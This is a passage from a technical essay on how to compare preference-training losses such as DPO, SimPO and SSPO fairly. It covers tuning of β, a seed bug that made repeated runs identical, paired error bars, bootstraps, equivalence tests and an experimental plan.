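The one significant result has a different weakness. Li ran SimPO with a margin γ of 0.5 and a β of 0.1, which is common for DPO but not for SimPO, whose β has a different scale. Meng and colleagues searched β values from 2.0 to 2.5 and call tuning "crucial". Ahrabian and colleagues recommend 1.0 to 1.5, and Lee and colleagues used 2 for their Mistral and Llama SimPO baselines and 10 for Phi-2.

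The difference matters because of how SimPO weights the training pairs. Write $\Delta a$ for the chosen response's average log-probability per token minus the rejected response's. The strength of a pair's effect on the policy is proportional to

$$\beta\,\sigma(\gamma-\beta\,\Delta a)$$

At β = 2 and γ = 0.5, a pair that the policy ranks wrongly, with $\Delta a=-1$, has about five times as much influence on training as one that it ranks correctly, with $\Delta a=1$. At β = 0.1 and the same γ, it has only 8% more, so training keeps widening the gap between responses that the policy already ranks correctly. The chosen response clears the margin when $\Delta a$ exceeds γ/β, which is 0.25 at β = 2 but 5 at β = 0.1. A gap of 5 means that the chosen response's typical token has to be about 148 times as probable as the rejected one's. SimPO also has no reference model to limit how far the policy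 moves.

The analysis in *ξ-DPO* (2026) supports this explanation. It shows that β both scales SimPO's updates and controls how strongly training ignores pairs with large gaps. This makes the outcome very sensitive to β and a good value hard to find.

SimPO's deficit of 11.5 points is therefore evidence about SimPO at β = 0.1 rather than about SimPO in general. When Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned SimPO and DPO, the two methods scored within about a point of each other on Llama models. An unsuitable β may not fully explain the deficit, because SimPO did well on a larger model with the same setting. Rerunning SimPO at β = 2 on the 1.5-billion-parameter model would have taken only about 14 minutes per run on one GPU.

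Li defends the lack of tuning on the grounds that most practitioners use a method's published default settings and that searching settings separately for 20 losses would multiply the number of runs. That is a fair reason to test defaults, but 0.1 lies far outside the range that SimPO's inventors published. Li also argues that tuning is unlikely to change the conclusion, because no loss won and the top-ranked one had an effect of more than two standard deviations. But an effect that large is a reason to suspect a real difference. It failed the test because there were few runs and the threshold was strict.

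Default settings may also have lowered DPO's performance. All the losses used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, and nobody knows how they would rank if each used its best learning rate.

### Larger models and other tasks

The ranking changed completely when Li moved to a model with 7 billion parameters. The main score counts an answer only if it has the required format, while a lenient score also accepts answers in other formats.

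| Method | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 7 billion, lenient score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.2% | 75.8% | – |
| SFT | 54.4% | 76.4% | 80.3% |
| IPO | 52.2% | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| KTO | 51.2% | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% | 81.0% |

SimPO went from last place to first, swapping places with SFT. The models differed in more than size, because the larger one was trained with LoRA and the smaller one had all its weights trained. Li tested LoRA's effect on a 3-billion-parameter model, where it changed SFT's score by 0.3 points, DPO's by 1.6 and SimPO's not at all. This makes LoRA a less likely cause of the swap, though its effect could differ at 7 billion parameters.

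SimPO ranks first on the main score, which enforces the format rule, but fourth of the five methods on the lenient score, where DPO ranks first. Li notes that SimPO learned the required format especially well, and that some correct answers from the SFT model were missed because they were badly formatted. SimPO's 2-point lead over DPO on the main score is also small for a comparison without independent repeated runs. With 1,319 problems, the choice of problems alone gives each score a standard error of about 1 point.

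The safer finding is that SimPO's large deficit at 1.5 billion parameters disappeared at 7 billion. A team planning to train a 7-billion-parameter model should therefore not choose its loss function from experiments on a much smaller model, however many seeds those experiments use.

The methods scored almost the same outside the trained task. At 1.5 billion parameters, the best and worst of five methods were 19.3 points apart on GSM8K but only 0.54 points apart on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. With 5,000 problems and scores near 27%, each MATH score has a standard error of about 0.6 points, which is too large to rank the methods reliably. On three tests of general reasoning, the trained models averaged between 59.0% and 59.5%, compared with 59.3% for the untrained model.

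Li takes this to show that the choice of algorithm matters only on the trained task. One would also expect this result if 150 updates on grade-school problems had little effect on the model's other abilities, because the losses can't produce different results where training has no effect. Preference data usually cover a wide range of instructions, so the result provides little evidence about how the losses would compare on AlpacaEval 2 after training on UltraFeedback.

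### When changing the seed changes nothing

A fault in Li's first experiments caused runs with different seeds to make exactly the same updates, so repeating them was worthless. The framework shuffled the data with PyTorch's DistributedSampler, which has its own seed. That seed defaults to 0, and the framework never replaced it with the run's seed, so every run saw the data in the same order. Full fine-tuning with DPO also starts from fixed weights, so the runs had no other source of randomness.

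As a result, DPO at 1.5 billion parameters scored exactly 51.18% with seeds 42, 123 and 456. A standard deviation of zero might have passed for remarkable stability. Li found the fault, published it and retrained the five methods, which is more than most papers offer. The paper now contains three figures for the same loss, model and test:

| DPO score | Seeds | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
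| 51.18%, no variation | 3 | the original runs, with one data order |
| 49.08 ± 0.61% | 3 | the runs after the fix |
| 49.76 ± 2.27% | 5 | the comparison of 20 losses |

The first figure comes from a single run and is higher than all three runs after the fix. The other two averages differ by only 0.7 points, which could easily be due to chance. Part of the large gap between their standard deviations comes from the formula. The 0.61 comes from dividing by the number of runs, while the usual estimate divides by one less and gives 0.75. With only three and five runs, the remaining factor of three could also be due to chance.

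All five retrained methods scored lower on average after the fix than before it, by 0.2 to 4.8 points. The original data order may have been lucky for every method. Dodge and colleagues found that some orders were consistently better than others on the same dataset. The fix might also have changed something else in training.

The comparison of 20 losses contains a more serious inconsistency. Li reports that 12 of them each ended training with exactly the same loss value for all five seeds, and attributes this to the sampler. Yet all 20 have a standard deviation of at least 0.6 points in accuracy. Identical training should give identical models, and the test always took each model's most probable answer, so accuracy should not have varied for those 12. The paper doesn't explain this variation, and until someone does, the standard deviations are an uncertain basis for the significance tests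 and any calculation of their power.

The 7-billion-parameter results for SFT, DPO and SimPO have a reported variation of zero. They probably have the same fault, in which case each result comes from one run rather than two.

Experimenters can catch this fault by recording which examples appear in the first few batches. Different seeds should give different examples, and normally a different training loss from the first update onwards. Identical scores are also a warning, because if scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, two runs will solve the same number of 1,319 problems only about 2% of the time.

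However, different scores don't prove that the seed worked, because calculations on several GPUs can round numbers in a different order each time, and training can amplify these tiny differences. Melikidze and colleagues trained DPO five times with seed 42 and got a standard deviation of 0.4 points in the average score, compared with 0.3 across five different seeds. On AlpacaEval 2, the standard deviation was 0.8 with the seed fixed and 0.6 across seeds. Those scores would not have revealed a broken seed, so it is safer to check the order of the data directly. Changing the seed did matter for their reward models, where the standard deviation was 1.1 points across seeds and 0.4 with the seed fixed.

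## Planning and analysing a comparison

A claim that a method beats DPO depends on the difference between the two methods' average scores. Most error bars in this literature account for either the choice of prompts or the variation between training runs. The difference needs a single error bar that accounts for both, and for the choice of training pairs.

### Sources of chance

Five things could have turned out differently in a typical experiment with few labels:

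- which preference pairs the experimenters drew from the larger dataset
- the seed of each training run
- which prompts the benchmark contains
- which response each policy happened to sample for a prompt
- which verdict the judge happened to give

The random draw of preference pairs gets the least attention, though it may matter most when labels are scarce. In *On Sensitivity of Learning with Limited Labelled Data*, Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024) trained BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models, to classify text from 1,000 labels. They varied one source of chance at a time and averaged over the others, which took 1,000 runs for each source and dataset. Their importance score is positive when a source contributes more variation than the rest combined. It averaged 0.34 for the choice of labelled examples and 0.52 for the split into training, validation and test data, though the split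 also changed the test questions. Data order and initial weights scored 0.25 and 0.19 on tasks with two classes, and mostly lower on tasks with more classes. Classification isn't preference training, but Kim and colleagues' results had a spread of 2.6 points across three draws of 2,000 pairs, which suggests that the draw matters there too.

Tuning also adds random variation to results. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) found in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* that the choice of settings markedly affected results, as did data sampling and initial weights. Differences between subsets reflect the variation from tuning only if experimenters tune again on every subset, rather than just once.

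Two seeds are too few to measure seed variation. In *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning, Qwen3.5-9B scored 47.8% and 50.3% after KTO training with two seeds, which gives an estimated standard deviation of 1.8 points. With SimPO it scored 57.2% both times, which gives an estimate of zero. But the two SimPO runs differed by 1 to 2 points on several groups of questions, and these differences cancelled by chance in the overall score.

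### Pairing prompts and subsets

Much of this variation affects both methods alike. A hard prompt lowers both policies' scores, and a favourable sample of preference pairs probably helps both methods. If both methods are trained on the same subsets and evaluated on the same prompts, subtracting one score from the other before averaging removes the variation they share.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applies the formula for runs paired by seed to prompts, using the correlation between the two policies' scores on the same prompt. If each policy's mean score has a standard error of 1.3 points and this correlation is 0.5, the difference between the means also has a standard error of 1.3 points. Ignoring the pairing would give 1.8.

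This example seems typical. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared many pairs of models and found that the error of a paired difference is usually about as large as the error of one model's score. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that each solve about half the problems must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant without pairing, and by 8 points with pairing. Combining pairing with averaging over many answers to each problem lowers this threshold to between 2 and 4 points. Wang studied only tasks with correct answers, so the pattern may be different for judged win rates.

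### One formula for the difference

Suppose the experimenters draw $k$ subsets of the preference data and train both methods on each subset with $s$ seeds. All the policies answer the same $m$ prompts. The variance of the difference between the methods' average scores is then approximately

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{2a^2}{k}+\frac{2b^2}{ks}+\frac{c^2}{m}$$

- $a$ is the standard deviation of one method's score between subsets, after removing seed variation and whatever a subset does to both methods alike
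- $b$ is the standard deviation of one method's score between seeds on the same subset
- $c$ is the standard deviation, across prompts, of the difference between the two methods' scores on a prompt

The formula has factors of 2 because each method adds its own variation. It assumes that $a$ and $b$ are the same for both methods, that the subsets are independent draws, and that the prompts are independent. Related prompts violate the last assumption. On DROP, a benchmark with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for the grouping of questions by passage tripled the standard error.

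The luck in sampled responses and verdicts is part of $c$. With $K$ responses per prompt from each policy, each with its own verdict, Miller's analysis gives

$$c^2 = \omega^2+\frac{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}{K}$$

where ω² is the variance across prompts of the true difference, and $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the average variances of repeated scores on one prompt. In one of his examples, going from 1 response to 10 reduces $c$ from 67 points to 38. Averaging over training runs has a similar effect, because each run writes its own responses. Treating $c$ as constant therefore overstates the error somewhat when there are many runs. Setting the temperature to zero is a poor substitute for repeated sampling. It changes the policy's behaviour, and it can turn random variation into fixed differences between prompts, which repetition can't average out.

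#### A worked example

The values $a = 1$, $b = 1.5$ and $c = 40$ points are invented but plausible. Melikidze and colleagues measured between-seed standard deviations of 0.6 points for DPO and 3.6 for SimPO on AlpacaEval 2. Wang's rule of thumb would give a $c$ of about 44 points for a win rate of 26.5% if every verdict were a win or a loss.

The last column of the table gives the true difference that a test at the 0.05 level would detect 80% of the time. It is 2.8 times the standard error, because significance requires 1.96 standard errors and 80% power requires another 0.84.

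| Subsets | Seeds per subset | Prompts | Standard error | Detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 805 | 2.9 points | 8.2 points |
| 1 | 1 | 1,610 | 2.7 | 7.7 |
| 1 | 9 | 805 | 2.1 | 5.9 |
| 3 | 3 | 805 | 1.8 | 5.0 |
| 9 | 1 | 805 | 1.6 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 3 | 1,610 | 1.5 | 4.1 |

Nine runs per method are most useful when each run uses a different subset of the preference data and a new seed, because averaging the runs then reduces the variation from both. Repeating seeds on one subset does not reduce the effect of that subset, however many runs there are.

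Doubling the number of prompts helps little with one run per method but a lot with nine. Adding prompts is more useful than adding runs once $c^2/m$ is larger than the other two terms together. With these values, 805 prompts and one seed per subset, this is the case with four or more subsets. Adding prompts also usually costs less than adding training runs.

When a small experiment has low power, its significant results also exaggerate the true effect. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) describes this problem for language research in general. With a standard error of 2.9 points, a difference has to reach 5.7 points to be significant. If the new method's true lead is 2 points, this happens about 11% of the time, and the measured difference is then at least 2.8 times the true one. About 4% of these significant results favour the wrong method.

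Card and colleagues recommend calculating power before the experiment, for a range of plausible differences, and warn against calculating it afterwards from the observed difference. When no simple formula fits, they simulate the experiment many times with a chosen true difference and count how often the planned test detects it.

### From results to an error bar

To analyse a finished experiment, nobody needs to know $a$ and $b$ separately. For each subset, the analyst averages each method's scores over its seeds and subtracts one average from the other. If $S_D$ is the standard deviation of these $k$ differences,

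$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{S_D^2}{k}+\frac{c^2}{m}$$

Suppose the new method leads by 4.0, 6.5 and 3.0 points on three subsets (again invented values). The average lead is 4.5 points and $S_D$ is 1.8. With $c = 40$ and 805 prompts, the standard error is about 1.75. Because three subsets give only a rough estimate of $S_D$, the 95% interval should use a multiplier from the t distribution, here about 2.1 instead of 1.96. The interval then runs from 0.8 to 8.2 points. The same correction raises the detectable difference for three subsets with three seeds each from 5.0 to about 5.3 points.

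With only one subset, the analyst can't calculate $S_D$ and has to borrow an estimate. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) does this for seeds by pooling the variance from all the models trained with several seeds and applying it to those trained with one. This is better than assuming zero variance, but the estimate could be badly wrong for a method whose runs sometimes collapse.

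#### Resampling subsets as well as prompts

The bootstrap estimates error by repeatedly resampling the data with replacement and recalculating the result. Most bootstraps in this field resample only the test questions, so their intervals leave out variation between training seeds. *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (2026) states that its intervals have this limitation and reports the result for each seed separately. *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025) correctly pairs the methods by using the same resampled questions for each, and it averages over the seeds. But it doesn't resample the seeds, so its interval also leaves out the variation between them.

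Wang compared models that differed only in their training seed. On one question-answering benchmark, he found statistically significant differences more often than chance variation in the questions would explain. The models really did differ, although they were trained with the same method.

A bootstrap that compares the methods themselves works as follows:

1. Draw $k$ subsets with replacement, keeping all the runs of both methods on a subset together.
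2. Draw $m$ prompts with replacement and use the same prompts for every policy.
3. Recalculate the difference between the methods, refitting the regression if the score is a length-controlled win rate.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results.

Resampling the subsets also captures seed variation, so seeds don't need to be resampled separately. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages, and it is also unreliable with few subsets. Three subsets can form only ten different bootstrap samples, and resampling them understates their contribution to the standard error by about 18%. The formula with a t multiplier is safer until there are perhaps ten subsets.

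#### Small test sets

Normal approximations are also unreliable when there are few prompts. In simulations by Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*), nominal 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. The bootstrap had the same problem. If a policy passes all 20 prompts of a safety test, its estimated standard error is zero, so the usual interval includes only 100%. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative for proportions, runs from 84% to 100%.

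Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson intervals for single scores and Bayesian intervals for comparisons, including a version for paired questions. The choice of interval makes little difference with 805 prompts, but it matters for a small human sample, a specialist test, or one of MT-Bench's ten-question categories.

### SSPO and its matched control

With 1% of the labels, SSPO led DPO plus SFT, the control, by 0.2 points of length-controlled win rate and 1.1 points of raw win rate. Lee and colleagues report one score per cell, so the first row of the table is the closest match. Its standard error of 2.9 points gives 95% intervals of −5.5 to 5.9 and −4.6 to 6.8 for these leads, and 4.0 to 15.4 for SSPO's 9.7-point lead over plain DPO. Under the table's invented values, the lead over plain DPO is probably real, but the lead over the control could easily be chance.

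The raw gap allows a check that needs no invented values. A difference of 1.1 points is about nine of the 805 prompts. McNemar's test, which Card and colleagues describe as the standard one for paired results, uses only the prompts that one policy wins and the other loses. If SSPO alone wins $n_S$ prompts and the control alone wins $n_C$,

$$z = \frac{n_S-n_C}{\sqrt{n_S+n_C}}$$

and $z$ has to exceed 1.96. With a numerator of 9, that is possible only if the two policies had different outcomes on no more than about 20 prompts. Two separately trained policies almost certainly differ on far more than that. When Yorke had GPT-4.1 judge identical responses again, 21% of Arena-Hard outcomes changed. AlpacaEval 2's verdicts are probabilities, so the calculation is approximate, but the raw gap is very unlikely to be significant even if training involved no luck at all.

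The length-controlled gap comes from a regression, so McNemar's test doesn't apply, and a proper interval would require the verdicts and response lengths for every prompt. The gap is also too small to study with a benchmark of this size. With $c = 40$ and unlimited training runs, detecting a true difference of 0.2 points with 80% power would take more than 300,000 prompts. Detecting a difference of 1.1 points would take about 10,000.

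SSPO was also ahead with 10% of the labels, by 0.5 and 1.2 points. If the methods were equally good, SSPO would still lead at both label counts one time in four. The two kinds of win rate come from the same policies, so their agreement adds little evidence.

### Claims that two methods are equal

None of this shows that SSPO and its control are equal. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) explains that a small enough evaluation cannot detect any difference, so failing to find one does not prove that there is none. To claim equality, experimenters first have to declare a margin, the largest difference they would regard as unimportant. They then run two one-sided tests, one against the new method being better by at least that margin and one against it being worse by at least that margin. Both tests succeed when the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin.

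For the length-controlled gap of 0.2 points, the 90% interval runs from −4.6 to 5.0. The data therefore support equality only within about 5 points, which is more than most published differences between well-tuned losses. If the methods really are equal, establishing equality within 2 points with 80% power requires a standard error below 0.7. With $c = 40$, that takes at least 3,400 prompts, even with unlimited runs.

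The choice of margin can decide whether two models count as equivalent. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026), a comparison of five language-model designs, 5 of the 10 pairs counted as equivalent with a margin of 0.02 in the loss, and all 10 did with a margin of 0.03. A comparison isn't a proper test of equality if the margin was chosen after seeing the data. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls such margins "exclusion bounds" because they only show how large a difference the data rule out. The 5 points for SSPO are an exclusion bound.

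### Testing several methods or label counts

Comparing many methods against DPO raises the risk of a false positive, and the Bonferroni correction used for the 20 losses is stricter than necessary. Holm's method gives the same protection. The analyst sorts the $n$ p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/$n$, the next with 0.05/($n$−1), and so on, and stops at the first failure. If four variants have p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.021 and 0.30, only the first passes Bonferroni's threshold of 0.0125. Holm's thresholds are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, so the first three pass.

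The Benjamini-Hochberg method is more lenient. It finds the largest $i$ for which the $i$th smallest p-value is at most 0.05$i/n$, and accepts that result and all those with smaller p-values. This limits the expected share of false alarms among the accepted results to 5% if the tests are independent or positively related. The method suits a first screening of 20 losses when the promising ones will go on to a larger test.

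If the experimenters rank their comparisons by importance in advance, they can test them in that order, each at the full 0.05 level, and stop at the first one that isn't significant. The chance of any false positive stays at 5%, and the most important comparison loses no power.

### A plan for 500, 2,000 and 10,000 labels

Suppose a team has a method that, like SSPO, learns from labelled pairs and unpaired responses. The table sets out a full test of the method and a reduced one for a small laboratory. The team should decide every detail of the test before training.

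| | Full plan | Cheaper version |
|---|---|---|
| Label counts | 500, 2,000 and 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Model size | about 7 billion parameters | about 3 billion |
| Subsets per label count | 5 | 5 |
| Methods | new method, DPO plus SFT, plain DPO | new method, DPO plus SFT |
| Tuning | 6 settings per method on every subset | 4 settings per method on one extra subset |
| Final runs per method and subset | 2 | 1 |
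| Test prompts | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Detectable difference | about 3.8 points | about 5.0 points |
| Training for each pass over the data | about 110 GPU-days | about 2.3 GPU-days |

The detectable differences are calculated from the invented values and allow for the small number of subsets. A short pilot should replace those values with measured ones, because they vary a lot between tasks. In *Beyond statistical significance* (2025), for example, variation between seeds and between test samples was mostly below 1 point on a task that involved finding names in text. The training compute is extrapolated from Lee and colleagues' timings. On two A6000 GPUs, one pass for a 7-billion-parameter model with about 20,800 unpaired responses took them 2.7 hours with 611 pairs and 5.4 hours with 6,113.

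*Data.* The preference labels should come from people. The full plan needs a dataset of at least 50,000 pairs, because the five subsets of 10,000 shouldn't overlap. Each subset contains a set of 2,000 pairs, which contains a set of 500. This nesting makes the learning curve smoother, because less changes from one label count to the next.

*Controls.* The main comparison is with DPO plus SFT, which gets the same unpaired responses and the same maximum number of updates. The team also runs plain DPO to measure what the unpaired responses contribute. At 500 labels, it adds, on every subset but without further tuning, the two controls missing from the SSPO paper: SFT alone and the new method with shuffled pseudo-labels.

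*Tuning.* The team holds out a fifth of each subset for validation and counts it towards the label budget. It tries the same number of settings for every method, with β values in the range useful for that method, and saves several checkpoints per run so that it can also choose the training length. The team replaces a method's default setting only if another setting does better on the validation pairs by more than one standard error. With 500 labels, and so 100 validation pairs, one standard error is about 5 points of accuracy, so the team will usually keep the default.

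*Primary measure.* Two judges from different companies compare the new method's responses directly with those of DPO plus SFT, in both orders. The score is the new method's average win rate minus 50%, and the formula with $S_D$ gives its standard error. Tuning must not use the test prompts. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) is a good example. It compares a DPO variant with a DPO baseline for the same dataset, model and seed, on panels of 400 and 800 prompts that don't overlap with the 500 used for development. Response length, a few tasks with checkable answers and 200 human comparisons are secondary measures, mainly to detect a policy that only the judges prefer.

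The team tests the result at 2,000 labels first, then at 500, then at 10,000, and stops at the first result that isn't significant. If the team also wants to show that DPO plus SFT catches up at 10,000 labels, it sets an equivalence margin in advance. The smallest margin this design can support is about four points.

*Stopping.* The team trains on all five subsets and adds no more afterwards, but it may stop early if the new method is behind after three. Testing for an improvement at the 0.05 level after each of five equal batches of independent data would raise the chance of a false positive from 5% to about 14%. Giving up early does not raise that chance. Collapsed runs stay in the averages, because rerunning only the new method's failures would bias the comparison.

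The team publishes every run's score and the verdict on every prompt, so that others can calculate paired errors. Oh et al. set a good example by releasing their code, judge instructions, seeds and settings.

The smaller version needs 18 training runs, which take a little over a day on two GPUs for each pass over the data. Most of the saving comes from tuning only once, on a sixth subset. The 2,000 extra labels in that subset fall outside the budget, and the error bar no longer includes chance variation from tuning, so the experiment can support only the narrower claim that the new method is better with settings tuned on similar data. The claim also applies only to small models, since Li's ranking of losses reversed between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. A laboratory without enough compute for even this version should reduce the number of settings before the number of subsets. With one subset,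 it could again detect only differences of about 8 points or more, and it would have to take the error bar from someone else's experiment.
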